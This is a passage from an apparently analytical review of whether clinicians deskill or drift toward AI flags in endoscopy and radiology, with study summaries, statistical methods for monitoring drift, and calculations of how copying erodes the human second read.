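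The trial could have missed a loss of unaided skill. AI did not help the experienced endoscopists find more polyps, so they may not have relied on it much. The inexperienced ones gained many months of practice between the first and last phases, which could have offset a decline, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. More importantly, the measure excludes polyps under 5 mm. In the CT study, small nodules accounted for most of the change, and a similar loss in Norway would barely have changed the main result.

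*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre for three years. The centre had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, and the study compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and 2,356 without, matched for patient characteristics. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived continued to improve in the rooms without it, while those who had started below 25% did not change. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that there were 53 endoscopists, a broader sample than the Polish or Norwegian one.

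Regular work in rooms without AI might have kept the Japanese endoscopists in practice. But the Polish endoscopists also alternated between days with and without AI, so this alone cannot explain why the results differ. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the Japanese findings reassuring but notes that they come from a single centre and that developers of the AI were part of the study team. The patients were not randomised, and some of the improvement could have happened without AI.

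A stable detection rate can also hide a change in what doctors find. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that endoscopists in the Japanese study found about twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it. They suggest that the AI's marks draw attention to trivial growths and away from serious ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answers that there were few cancers, that they averaged about 2 cm across, and that unmeasured differences between the patients are a more likely cause. The reply seems stronger on this point, because it is hard to see how marks on small polyps would make an endoscopist overlook a 2 cm tumour. The dispute concerns what happens while the AI is on, but the same question applies after its removal, when a total count would not show whether doctors were finding more of one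 kind of lesion and fewer of another.

Taken with the Norwegian and Japanese results, the Polish study is reason to test for deskilling but too weak a basis for assuming that it happens. There is even less evidence in radiology. No 2026 study appears to have tested practising radiologists without AI after months of using it, so there is neither a replication of Wu's result nor a null result.

### From a moving camera to a still film

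Any part of the Polish fall in adenoma detection that came from hurried or careless camera work is weak evidence about how radiologists read chest X-rays. An endoscopist has to steer round folds in the bowel, clean the lining and withdraw slowly. A lapse in any of these lowers the detection rate, because the camera may never show an adenoma that is there. A radiologist has the complete image when she opens a chest X-ray, though she can still overlook part of it or dismiss what she sees.

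Both tasks involve visual search. Another letter on the Polish study, by Levartovsky and Kopylov, cites an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI was on. Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that users come to look for the AI's marks instead of polyps. Taib's mammogram readers also searched slightly less with AI. Both experiments measured this effect while the AI was running, so they don't show whether it carries over after the AI is removed.

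Chest CT lies between the two. A radiologist scrolls through a stack of images looking for nodules that may appear on only a few of them, so sustained attention matters more than on a single film. Small nodules visible on CT may not show on a chest X-ray, so the part of the CT result that came from nodules of 5 mm or less may not apply to X-ray reading.

One advantage of colonoscopy as evidence is that a pathologist examines the growths doctors remove, so a lower adenoma rate means fewer true findings. On chest X-rays, a drop in reported nodules could partly reflect fewer false positives.

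### Residents and chest X-rays

*Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025) deals more explicitly with deskilling than any other chest X-ray study, but it did not test anyone after long AI use. Eight radiology residents in Brescia scored 150 X-rays from 0 to 18 for how badly COVID-19 had affected the lungs. Each resident read 50 X-rays without AI, 50 with AI available at the click of a button, and 50 with the AI's scores always on the screen.

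When the AI was optional, the residents asked for it on 70% of films. Their errors, measured against the consensus of five radiologists, were significantly smaller in both settings with AI. They also agreed more with one another. The intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when all readers give identical scores, rose from 0.665 without AI to 0.788 with AI on request and 0.813 with AI always visible. Because this AI was more accurate than the average radiologist, copying it would have been enough to produce both improvements.

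Savardi and colleagues also looked at films on which the AI was wrong by more than 2 points, the largest error that experienced radiologists considered acceptable. They report that the residents resisted these errors. This is encouraging, but it concerns the AI's influence on the film being read, and the study calls it resilience to deskilling only in the sense that a reader who still notices errors has not handed over the task. The residents never returned to unaided reading after a long period with AI. Scoring the severity of a known disease also differs from searching a film for something that may not be there, which is the task in which readers miss unflagged abnormalities.

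Other studies suggest that trainees can learn from AI. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a randomised trial in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. After training, those who had learned with computer-aided diagnosis scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught in person by an expert and 38 for those who had studied alone. *Artificial intelligence in Medical Education* reviews two experiments with medical students. Cheng and colleagues found that AI training improved their detection of hip fractures, but Dao and colleagues found no significant benefit for chest X-rays. The students practised on 100 hip cases but only 15 chest films, and the chest program was less accurate and had to identify several kinds of finding. Radiologists at work see far more than 15 films with AI, but these experiments used AI for teaching rather than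 routine reporting.

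## How to measure drift in a working department

A department that uses a triage system already stores the AI's result and the radiologist's report for every film. To find out whether its radiologists are drifting toward the flags, it also needs readings made without knowledge of the AI output and, for at least some films, the correct answer. It can get these blinded readings by running the AI before launch without showing radiologists its output, and by hiding the output on a few randomly chosen films afterwards.

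### Silent running before launch

In silent running, or shadow mode, the AI analyses every new film but clinical staff cannot see its output. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, ran Annalise's chest X-ray program this way at seven NHS trusts in Greater Manchester for two months in 2024, on 13,802 films that GPs had requested. They wanted to decide which of the program's 124 possible findings should move a film up the queue. The program would have flagged 10.8% of these films if they had counted only 18 findings, and 21.6% with the 32 they chose.

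To get a baseline for drift, the department compares each hidden AI output with the radiologist's report on the same film. Radiologists can't copy an output they haven't seen, so if they already do worse on the abnormal films that the AI misses, as in the faint-film example, the department will know not to mistake that gap for drift later.

Silent running also shows whether the AI works on local patients. *The silent trial* describes a program for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. Its area under the curve, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it, fell from 0.90 to 0.50 on live data, no better than guessing. The developers traced the fall to changes in the patients' ages, in which kidney was blocked and in the image format. After they corrected for these, the figure returned to between 0.85 and 0.91. If a hospital repaired such a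 program only after launch, its doctors would start to agree with it more because it had become more accurate, and a chart of agreement would look like drift.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance on silent trials in healthcare, so each department has to write its own rules. To measure drift, the department should use the software version and threshold that will go live. It can lengthen the baseline with little effort by running the same version on stored films from before anyone there used AI, though its staff and equipment may have changed since then. Silent running cannot establish how the AI will change clinical decisions, as *High Time for Pathology AI* notes, so the department also needs independent readings from after the launch.

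### Hiding the output on random films

After launch, the software picks a small random share of films, perhaps one in twenty, as AI-withheld films. Each of them goes through these steps:

1. The AI analyses the film and stores its output, but the screen shows "AI result pending".
2. The software places the film in the queue without using the output.
3. The radiologist reads the film and records a yes or no for each finding that the AI looks for.
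4. The software locks that reading and reveals the AI output.
5. The radiologist looks again wherever the two differ, changes the report if necessary and signs it. The software keeps both versions.

The screen must show whether the AI's output is hidden or negative. If the two looked the same, the radiologist would take a missing flag to mean that the AI had found nothing, and her reading would not be independent of the AI.

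Where the AI sorts the list, a film's usual place reveals the AI's output even if the software hides it. The software could put films with hidden outputs at random points in the list, but a patient with a pneumothorax might then wait much longer than under the AI's ordering. Scattering these films through the first part of the list would keep the wait short and delay other patients by only a few minutes. If the software never hid the output for films on which the AI flags a possible pneumothorax, radiologists could infer from a hidden output that the AI had not flagged one.

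Every patient still gets the AI check, though it may help less when it comes after the radiologist's own reading. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI output from the start. The other eight recorded a reading before they saw it, as on an AI-withheld film, and did not take noticeably longer. After seeing it, they changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, even though they had disagreed with the AI on well over a thousand.

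Radiologists who reject a correct flag after it is revealed may have good reasons to stand by their readings, or they may be reluctant to reopen a decision. A department should therefore count these rejections. If there are many, a colleague could settle disagreements between the radiologist and the system before the report goes out.

### Why a first reading may differ from an unaided one

A radiologist who reads a film with the AI output withheld knows that the output will follow. In *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance for makers of software that marks suspicious areas, the FDA warns that readers may report less in the first reading than they otherwise would ("undercall"). The AI then seems more helpful than it is. Many chest imaging studies are open to this problem. According to *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance*, 20 of them showed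 readers the AI output immediately after they recorded a diagnosis.

The FDA suggests randomly assigning some cases to an unaided reading only, and telling the reader which cases these are only after the first reading. In a hospital, those patients would lose the AI check. The department could preserve it by sending the AI's output on those films to a colleague the same day, so that the radiologist can't count on a chance to revise her reading before she signs it.

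If undercalling stayed constant, it would largely cancel out in year-to-year comparisons. But a radiologist who gets used to the safety net may undercall more over time, which would make her first readings worse even if her unaided ability had not changed. Or she might search withheld films harder because she knows that the software records her first answer. The department can estimate the net effect by comparing the last month of silent running with the first month of withheld films, when radiologists have had little time to drift.

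### Splitting a rise in agreement into its parts

Suppose the department measures agreement with the AI just after launch and again a year later.

| | After launch | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on films with the output shown | 88% | 93% | +5 points |
| Agreement on AI-withheld films | 85% | 87% | +2 points |
| Difference (same-film influence) | 3 points | 6 points | +3 points |

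Because the software chose the withheld films at random, they should be as difficult as the others on average. The difference in agreement between the two groups therefore measures the effect of showing the output. This same-film influence grew from 3 points to 6. Agreement also rose by 2 points on withheld films, where the output could have no direct effect, and this rise is the carry-over. The 5-point rise in agreement on films shown with the output is the sum of the 2-point carry-over and the 3-point increase in same-film influence.

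Part of the 2 points may come from other changes, such as new staff or easier films. Such changes are less likely to explain the growth in same-film influence, because most of them affect both groups of films.

A department can also estimate how much the AI's output influences the reading of the same film when every radiologist saw that output. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, the program flagged a finding when its score reached 0.6. Findings that score just above and just below 0.6 look much alike, so if radiologists report far more of those just above, the flag is the likely cause. Radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 20% of findings scored between 0.55 and 0.59, and 48% of those scored between 0.60 and 0.65. Those who read the film before seeing the output reported 25% and 40%.

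In a statistical model of all the scores, the jump at the threshold was 24 points for radiologists who saw the AI output from the start and 11 points for those who read the X-ray first. But the radiologists who read first changed so few answers after seeing the output that the flag probably doesn't explain most of their jump. The 13-point difference between the groups is therefore a better estimate of the effect of seeing the flag early. A department can make a similar correction using its silent period, when radiologists can't see the flags and any jump at the threshold must have another cause.

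Routine records have shown this kind of influence in UK breast screening, where two people read each mammogram. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that the two readers agreed more often when the more experienced one read first. If the second reader worked independently, the order should make no difference.

### Finding out who was right

To tell whether the radiologists are learning or deferring, the department has to establish which films were actually abnormal, because splitting a rise in agreement into parts does not distinguish the two.

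A panel of experts can set the correct answers for a sample of films, if they know neither the AI output nor the radiologist's reading. The FDA advises that these experts should not also be the readers under test. Even a large panel is an imperfect standard. In the study of dog X-rays, 10 to 13 radiologists judged each film, and a finding counted as present if at least half of them reported it, but their agreement with one another was weak.

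Later scans and diagnoses can also show whether a reading was correct, but patients are more likely to have a CT scan if someone has reported an abnormality. Films that the AI and the radiologist both marked as normal are rarely checked this way. If the department analyses only the films with a confirmed answer, it will leave out most of the abnormalities that both missed, an error known as verification bias.

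A cancer registry avoids part of this problem because it includes patients whose X-ray report was normal. Bramley and colleagues linked their region's lung cancer registry to its stored X-rays, but excluded cancers whose report had described no abnormality, because moving those X-rays up the queue would not have changed the patients' care. A department measuring drift should include those cancers, because the radiologist and the AI both missed some of them.

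### Signs of learning and deference

Even before it has the correct answers, the department can look for signs of drift by examining flagged and unflagged films separately, as Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues did with the embolism scans. At the start, the hypothetical radiologist agrees with 42.5% of flags and calls 94.1% of unflagged films normal. If she copies the AI on 15% of all films, these figures rise to 51.1% and 95.0%.

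If the radiologist copies the AI on 15% of unflagged films but on no flagged ones, overall agreement rises only from 84.8% to 85.5%. Her catch rate still falls from 80% to 68%, the same as if she had copied the AI on flagged films too. A department that watches only overall agreement would probably miss that drop.

If the department knows the correct reading of each film, it can count the films that the radiologist and the AI both got wrong, separately for abnormal and normal films, and compare each count with the number expected if their errors were unrelated. The table shows this comparison for 10,000 films.

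| Radiologist | Joint misses: expected | Joint misses: actual | Joint false alarms: expected | Joint false alarms: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 20 | 45 | 45 |
| Improved | 10 | 10 | 27 | 27 |
| Copies on 15% of films | 19 | 32 | 52 | 173 |

The copying radiologist repeats 173 of the AI's 900 false flags, or 19%, compared with 5% at the start. Counting repeated false flags is a much faster way to detect copying than waiting for the catch rate to fall, because the AI raises nine false flags for every abnormal film it misses. It does not work for a radiologist who defers to the AI only when there is no flag.

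Withheld films also show how often radiologists change their minds after the reveal, and whether the change helps or harms. Rosbach and colleagues divided harmful changes by all the AI-assisted answers. This rate depends on how often the AI is wrong, so it would fall after a good software update even if readers deferred to the AI just as much. A better measure of drift is how often radiologists change their reading when they have the opportunity.

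On 2,000 withheld films, the hypothetical radiologist and the AI would disagree 304 times at first. She would be right in 187 of these cases and the AI in 117. If she changes her reading to match the AI's in a fifth of disagreements, regardless of who is right, she makes about 37 harmful changes and 23 helpful ones. A radiologist who has learned where the AI is reliable would change her reading mostly in the 117 cases where it is right. The harmful changes also differ in importance, because in 16 of the 187 cases she has found an abnormality that the AI missed, and in the other 171 she has dismissed a false flag.

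### Discrimination, threshold and kappa

Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates how well a reader tells abnormal films from normal ones (discrimination, written d′) from how much evidence she requires before calling a film abnormal (her threshold, written c). If H is the share of abnormal films that she reports and F is the share of normal films that she reports, then

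d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means a stricter reader.

| Radiologist | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Improved | 3.16 | 0.30 |
| Stricter, same skill | 2.48 | 0.72 |
| Copies on 15%: all films | 2.47 | 0.34 |
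| Copies on 15%: flagged films | 1.82 | −0.04 |
| Copies on 15%: unflagged films | 2.19 | 0.63 |

These measures identify the improved radiologist and the stricter one immediately. The copying radiologist's results over all films have barely changed since the start. Her copying shows only when the department analyses flagged and unflagged films separately, because she now seems lenient on flagged films and strict on unflagged ones. As with the gap in misses, the department should compare the result with its silent baseline.

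Many studies summarise agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two readers would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the invented radiologist and the AI, observed agreement is 84.8% and chance agreement is 74.0%, so kappa is 0.42. It rises to 0.49 if she improves and to 0.51 if she copies the AI on 15% of films. Kappa is no better than simple agreement at distinguishing improvement from copying, because it counts agreement on a wrong answer the same as agreement on a right one.

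Kappa also depends on how common disease is. If only 1% of the department's films were abnormal, kappa would drop from 0.42 to 0.08, even with the radiologist and the AI each as accurate as before. Simple agreement would rise slightly, to 85.9%. A department that started to X-ray more healthy people could therefore mistake the drop in kappa for radiologists drifting away from the AI's flags.

Kappa is similarly ambiguous when it measures agreement between human readers. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had eight pathologists judge 658 cases with and without AI. With AI, a version of kappa for several readers rose from 0.55 to 0.76, and accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%. Some of the added agreement must have come from the pathologists being right more often, but some may have come from them sharing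 the AI's mistakes, and kappa cannot separate the two.

### Following radiologists over time

Comparing two periods uses only part of the data. Mixed-effects logistic regression uses every reading and allows for the fact that some radiologists always agree with the AI more than others do. It models the log-odds that a reading agrees with the AI:

log-odds of agreement = b₀ + b₁ × time + b₂ × shown + b₃ × (time × shown) + u

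"Time" runs from 0 at launch to 1 a year later, and "shown" is 1 if the radiologist could see the output and 0 if not. The percentages in the earlier example give the following values, if we leave out differences between radiologists:

- b₀ = 1.73, the starting level on withheld films (85%).
- b₁ = 0.17, the carry-over, which takes withheld films to 87%.
- b₂ = 0.26, the same-film influence at launch, which takes shown films from 85% to 88%.
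- b₃ = 0.43, the growth in same-film influence over the year.

They add up to 2.59, the log-odds of 93%. The last term, u, is each radiologist's departure from the average. At the second trust in the study by Luis and colleagues, u had an estimated standard deviation of about 0.38. If a typical reader there accepted 70% of the AI's outputs, one reader in six would be expected to accept more than 77%, and another one in six less than 61%. Because readers saw the output on every film, the model had no term for "shown" and could not separate carry-over from same-film influence. A department should also let the time trend vary between radiologists, since otherwise one person who changes a lot can look like a trend in the whole group.

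Once the correct answers are available, the department can use the same method to test for drift more directly. It analyses only the abnormal films and models whether the radiologist reported the abnormality, with three predictors: time, whether the AI flagged the film, and the product of the two. A positive coefficient for the product means the gap in reporting between flagged and unflagged films is growing.

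A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart tracks how often one radiologist agrees with the AI, film by film. The department first sets a reference rate of agreement, such as 70%. The line on the chart goes up by 0.3 (1 − 0.70) each time she agrees and down by 0.7 each time she disagrees. If she keeps agreeing at the reference rate, the line fluctuates around zero. If she starts to agree 80% of the time, it climbs by about 10 over the next 100 films. Chance alone would typically move it by about 4.6 over that many films, so the department draws limits that widen as films accumulate and investigates when the line crosses one.

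Luis and colleagues used one reference rate for all the readers at a trust. With that choice, the measured drift of a reader who has always agreed with the AI 80% of the time will climb steadily, even though she hasn't changed. Each radiologist's own rate in her first months would be a better reference.

The AI's output needs a chart too, because it can shift even when the software stays the same. For each finding, Luis and colleagues predicted the chance of a flag from the patient's age and sex, then tested whether the odds had doubled or halved. When the expected chance of a flag is 10%, the test for a doubling adds 0.60 for each flagged film and subtracts 0.10 for each unflagged one. They set the limits by simulation so that a stable program would trigger a false alarm on about 5% of charts. At the first trust, the charts signalled a change for three of one program's findings and one of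 the other's, though neither vendor had updated its software. Some of these signals may have been false alarms, since a department that runs 20 unrelated charts with these limits has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Changes that can look like drift

The charts and models depend on good records. For every film, the department should store the software version, the threshold and the list of findings that trigger a flag. In Manchester, for example, expanding that list from 18 findings to 32 doubled the share of flagged films. The department should also record the patient's age, sex and source of referral, and which radiologist read the film, so that a change in patients or staff isn't mistaken for a change in behaviour.

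Measured agreement also depends on how the department extracts findings from written reports. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues used language-processing software to identify diagnoses in the radiologists' reports. If such software misreads 5% of reports and the true agreement with the AI is 85%, the measured agreement is 81.5%. If a new version misreads only 2%, measured agreement rises to 83.6%, a 2.1-point increase as large as the carry-over in the example above. Running the new version on the old reports as well would reveal the cause. Having radiologists tick a box for each finding would also reveal it, although a new reporting screen can change what they report.

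The department has to keep all of these records for years. Luis and colleagues used a platform that deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days, and they lost the image quality and AI output records from one of their two trusts before they could analyse them.

### How many films it takes

The catch rate is the measure that matters most for safety, and it is also the hardest to measure. To detect a fall from p₁ to p₂, the department needs about this many AI-missed films in each period:

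n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% if nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the stated size. For a fall from 80% to 68%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.2176) / 0.0144, or about 206 films from each period. Only 1% of the invented department's films are abnormal ones that the AI missed, so it would need about 20,600 films before the change and another 20,600 after it.

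The seven Manchester trusts would need about three months to collect that many films from GP referrals. A radiologist who reads 31 films a day would need about 665 working days, or roughly three years, for each period, so drift in one person's catch rate is almost impossible to detect from routine work. Even for a whole department, the 206 missed films would be scattered among some 16,900 unflagged ones, far more than an expert panel could read.

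A department that withholds the AI output on one film in twenty would need 412,000 films in each period to measure the catch rate on withheld films alone. Agreement is easier to measure because every withheld film counts. Detecting a rise in agreement from 85% to 87% takes about 4,700 withheld films in each period. A hospital as busy as Yongin Severance, with about 6,850 adult chest X-rays a month, could collect that many in seven months if it withheld the output on one film in ten.

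Measuring drift on false flags requires the smallest sample. The department needs about 80 false flags in each period to detect a rise from 5% to 19% in the share that radiologists repeat. The AI would produce that many in about 900 films, and the panel would have to check about 160 flagged films to find them.

All these figures assume that each reading is a separate piece of evidence. If radiologists differ in how much they drift, a department with only a few of them can't learn much about radiologists in general, however many films they read.

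### Test sets with known AI errors

Because AI misses are scarce, a department can collect them in advance. Ten radiologists might each read 100 old films, 21 of which show an abnormality that the AI missed. That gives 210 readings of AI-missed films out of 1,000 readings in total. Getting the same 210 from routine work would take about 21,000 readings. Each radiologist should have a different selection if possible, because ten readings of the same very hard film are not independent evidence. If the AI's output is visible on half of each radiologist's films and hidden on the other half, the test can also separate carry-over from the influence of seeing the output on the same film.

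The FDA advises manufacturers against choosing test cases by how the device performed on them. This matters less to a department that only wants to know whether its radiologists do worse on films chosen this way than they did a year ago, but the test results still don't represent everyday error rates. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* dealt with a similar problem by recalculating its results for a population in which 0.6% of women have cancer. Recalculating corrects the proportions of cases, but not any effect that the unusual mix had on the readers.

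This effect could be large. The AI misses an abnormality on one film in a hundred in the invented department, but on one in five in this test set. A radiologist who finds four of the AI's misses in the first half hour will probably stop relying on it for the rest of the session, and the test will then understate how much she defers to it in her daily work. Withholding the number of abnormal cases, as in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, does not stop readers from working it out.

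Radiologists may also remember the films. The FDA recommends waiting at least four weeks between two readings of the same case. It also suggests that manufacturers that reuse test cases limit how often each one appears and draw them at random from a pool that keeps growing. A department that tests its radiologists every year could follow the same advice.

Mixing test films one at a time into the ordinary worklist would make them harder to notice. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose a similar test for AI users in general, called a reliance drill. An organisation secretly puts mistakes into the AI's output and checks whether the user notices, much as companies send staff fake phishing emails. In a radiology department, the software could suppress a correct flag on a live film and restore it before the radiologist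 signs the report. Suitable films would be plentiful, because the AI correctly flags 900 abnormal films for every 100 it misses. But many of these abnormalities would be obvious, so radiologists would catch a larger share of them than of the AI's real misses.

Hunter and colleagues warn that a drill could coincide with an emergency, that staff may become anxious if they expect to be tricked, and that some may over-correct and trust the AI too little. Over-correction would also spoil the measurement, because each drill would change the behaviour that the next one is meant to measure. Testing radiologists with old films on which the AI made a real mistake puts no current patient at risk of a wrong report. But radiologists may recognise these films as tests if the patient has no recent history in the hospital's records, and the department has to keep the test reports out of real patients' files.

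## What drift does to the value of the human second read

The human second read is the radiologist's check of a film that the AI has already processed. In the hypothetical department, the AI is wrong on 1,000 of 10,000 films (100 misses and 900 false flags). Whenever the radiologist copies the AI's reading of one of those films, the error goes into her report.

### The cost of copying

For an abnormal film to become a joint miss, the AI has to miss it and the radiologist then has to miss it too. She always does so on the films where she copies the AI (the copying share, c), and sometimes does so when she judges the film herself:

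joint-miss rate = (1 − AI sensitivity) × [(1 − c) × (1 − reader sensitivity) + c]

With the department's figures, this rate is 0.10 × [(1 − c) × 0.20 + c], which is 2% of abnormal films if she never copies (c = 0) and 10% if she always does (c = 1). By the same reasoning, she clears 900 × (1 − c) × 0.95 false flags.

| Copying share (c) | AI misses she catches, of 100 | False flags she clears, of 900 | Her sensitivity | Her specificity |
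|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 855 | 80% | 95% |
| 0.15 | 68 | 727 | 81.5% | 94.3% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 428 | 85% | 92.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 90% | 90% |

Each extra percentage point of copying leads her to report 1.8 more of the abnormal films the AI flagged and 0.8 fewer of those it missed. It also adds a net 4.5 false alarms, because she repeats about 8.6 more of the AI's false flags and raises about 4.1 fewer of her own.

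At c = 0.5, the radiologist reports 50 more abnormal films than before but catches only half as many of the AI's misses. A department that grades radiologists by sensitivity would see only the improvement. If the hospital justified the AI by assuming that a person would catch what it missed, it has lost half of that protection.

Radiologists who drift toward an AI's readings may gain many detections and lose many others. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Lung Cancer Screening* describes a chest X-ray comparison in which radiologists missed 91 nodules that the AI detected, and the AI missed 68 that radiologists detected. A radiologist who adopted every AI result would have gained the 91 and lost the 68. In another 89 patients, neither found the nodule at first.

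### Who has the last word

In ordinary chest X-ray work the radiologist's report is final, so the hospital misses whatever she misses. A hospital could instead send a film for review whenever either the AI or the radiologist flags it as abnormal. It would then miss only the abnormal films that neither flags, if the reviewer makes no mistakes.

| Copying share (c) | Abnormal films missed if the report is final | Abnormal films missed if either positive triggers review | Films to review |
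|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 20 | 2,285 |
| 0.15 | 185 | 32 | 2,212 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 60 | 2,043 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1,800 |

The same drift halves the number of missed films under the first rule and multiplies it by five under the second. This is probably why people who argue about deference often misunderstand each other. Those who think of the radiologist as the decision-maker see her getting better, while those who think of her as one of two safeguards see the loss of a safeguard.

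At every copying share below 1, though, the review rule misses fewer abnormal films. A hospital that treats the report as final loses much of the benefit of having both an independent radiologist and the AI. At c = 0, for example, the radiologist dismisses 180 abnormal films that the AI had flagged, and nobody looks at them again.

Reviewing 2,285 films to save 180 takes a lot of work, so a hospital might review only the disagreements. There are 1,520 of these at c = 0 and 760 at c = 0.5. A manager would see the review list halve and might take this as a sign that the AI and the staff were working well together. Amoei and colleagues propose that an independent second clinician should settle disagreements, because a team that routinely deferred to either side would adopt that side's errors. The second clinician can help only with the disagreements that still occur.

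One hip-fracture study suggests how much the either-positive rule can achieve when the radiologist and the AI make different errors. In *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures*, only 2 of 197 fractures (1.0%) were missed by both. The researchers only calculated the rule's effect, so they did not test whether a reviewer would have upheld the correct calls.

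### What arbitration keeps and throws away

British breast screening offers a better test, because an arbitration panel settles disagreements between the two readers of each mammogram. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader's decision with a Google AI's in the records of 45,602 women from two London centres. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases under each centre's usual rules. Sensitivity is only about 50% because the study counted any cancer diagnosed within 39 months, so its 723 cancers include many that the original screening had missed.

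| | Two human readers | One human reader and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers recalled by at least one reader | 403 (55.7%) | 473 (65.4%) |
| Cancers recalled after arbitration | 347 (48.0%) | 356 (49.2%) |
| Women without cancer recalled by at least one reader | about 3,900 (8.7%) | about 5,300 (11.8%) |
| Women without cancer recalled after arbitration | about 1,600 (3.5%) | about 1,400 (3.2%) |

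The counts here are calculated from the published percentages. With the AI as second reader, 70 more cancers reached the recall stage, but only nine of them remained after arbitration. The arbitration panels also spared about 3,900 women without cancer a recall, roughly 33 for each cancer they decided not to recall.

The panels overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. Doctors found 80 of these cancers only later, between screening rounds or at the next round. Counting all 93 as failures of human judgement would be too harsh. The researchers could check the location in 84 of the women, and in 36 of them the AI had flagged the woman without marking the cancer correctly. In 24, it had marked the cancer and nothing else. Three-quarters of the 93 women also had earlier mammograms, which the AI does not use. A panel that saw no change since the last round had a reason to dismiss the AI's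 mark.

On its own, the AI recalled 27% of the cancers that appeared between rounds and 29% of those found at the next round. Adding the human first reader raised these figures to 32% and 34%. The first readings were independent of the AI because the readers had made them years before anyone ran it. A radiologist who has worked beside the AI for years might add less.

The panels saw the AI's marks after looking at the mammograms, so their decisions were not independent of it, but all except one of the readers were new to AI. The panels rejected 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false recalls. Warren and colleagues acknowledge that daily experience may change the AI's influence on arbitrators. If panels drifted toward the AI, they would probably recall some of the 93 cancers, but also more women without cancer. The result therefore describes panels at the start of AI use and may not hold after five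 years.

The scheme is also easier to staff in breast screening than it would be for chest X-rays. Arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, and from 2,558 to 3,125 at the one that arbitrates every recall. Total reading time still fell by an estimated 36% and 44%, because the AI replaced a human reader. Most chest X-rays have only one human reader, so all of the arbitration would be extra work.

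A second human reader can also find much of what an AI would. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* examined 3,902 emergency head CT scans read by two people. The AI tools flagged 24 brain bleeds that the first reader had missed. The second reader found 16 of these and missed the other eight. The researchers did not re-examine the 3,517 scans that both readers and all three tools had called negative, so these figures exclude any bleed that all of them missed.

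### When copying is uneven

The formula assumes that the radiologist copies the AI on randomly selected films. In practice, copying probably depends on how hard the film is, whether the AI flagged it and how sure she feels.

**Difficulty.** Copying the AI on hard films weakens the second read more than copying at random, even though it raises the radiologist's sensitivity more. In the faint-film example, where she and the AI both do badly on 200 faint films, she catches 50 of the AI's 100 misses by reading independently. If she copies the AI on a random 15% of abnormal films, she catches 42 or 43. If she copies it on the same number of films but all of them are faint, she catches only 26, while her sensitivity rises to 83.0% instead of 81.5%.

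There is some evidence that an AI misses more on scans that radiologists disagree about, and that people often adopt an AI's wrong answers. *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application* tested a program that looks for neck fractures on CT. Two radiologists disagreed on 25 scans, about 8% of the total, and those scans contained 7 of the program's 15 misses. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which is not a radiology study, looked at 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. The AI got 76 of them wrong, and people who saw its wrong answers adopted them more than half the time.

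**Flagged and unflagged films.** A radiologist who copies the AI on half of the flagged films, but judges every unflagged film herself, still catches 80 of the AI's misses. Her sensitivity rises to 89%, and her specificity falls to about 90% because she clears only 428 false flags. One who copies the AI on half of the unflagged films, but judges every flagged film herself, clears 855 false flags and catches only 40 misses. Her sensitivity falls to 76%, which is lower than it would be without the AI. An average copying share does not distinguish these two radiologists, although the first is twice as likely to catch a pneumothorax that the AI has missed.

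Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, give figures for each direction. Seven radiologists looked for fractures on 336 X-rays of 48 children with brittle bone disease, first alone and then, at least eight weeks later, with a commercial AI. The AI was clearly weaker than the radiologists, missing 80 of the 206 fractures, while the average radiologist reading alone missed 41.4.

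With the AI, the radiologists' accuracy in judging individual fractures rose from 76.3% to 80.0% because they marked far fewer fractures that were not there. But they also missed more real ones, 47.1 each on average. They were right 89% of the time when they added a fracture that the AI had marked, but only 54% of the time when they withdrew one that it had not marked. They nevertheless made two and a half times as many of these withdrawals as additions.

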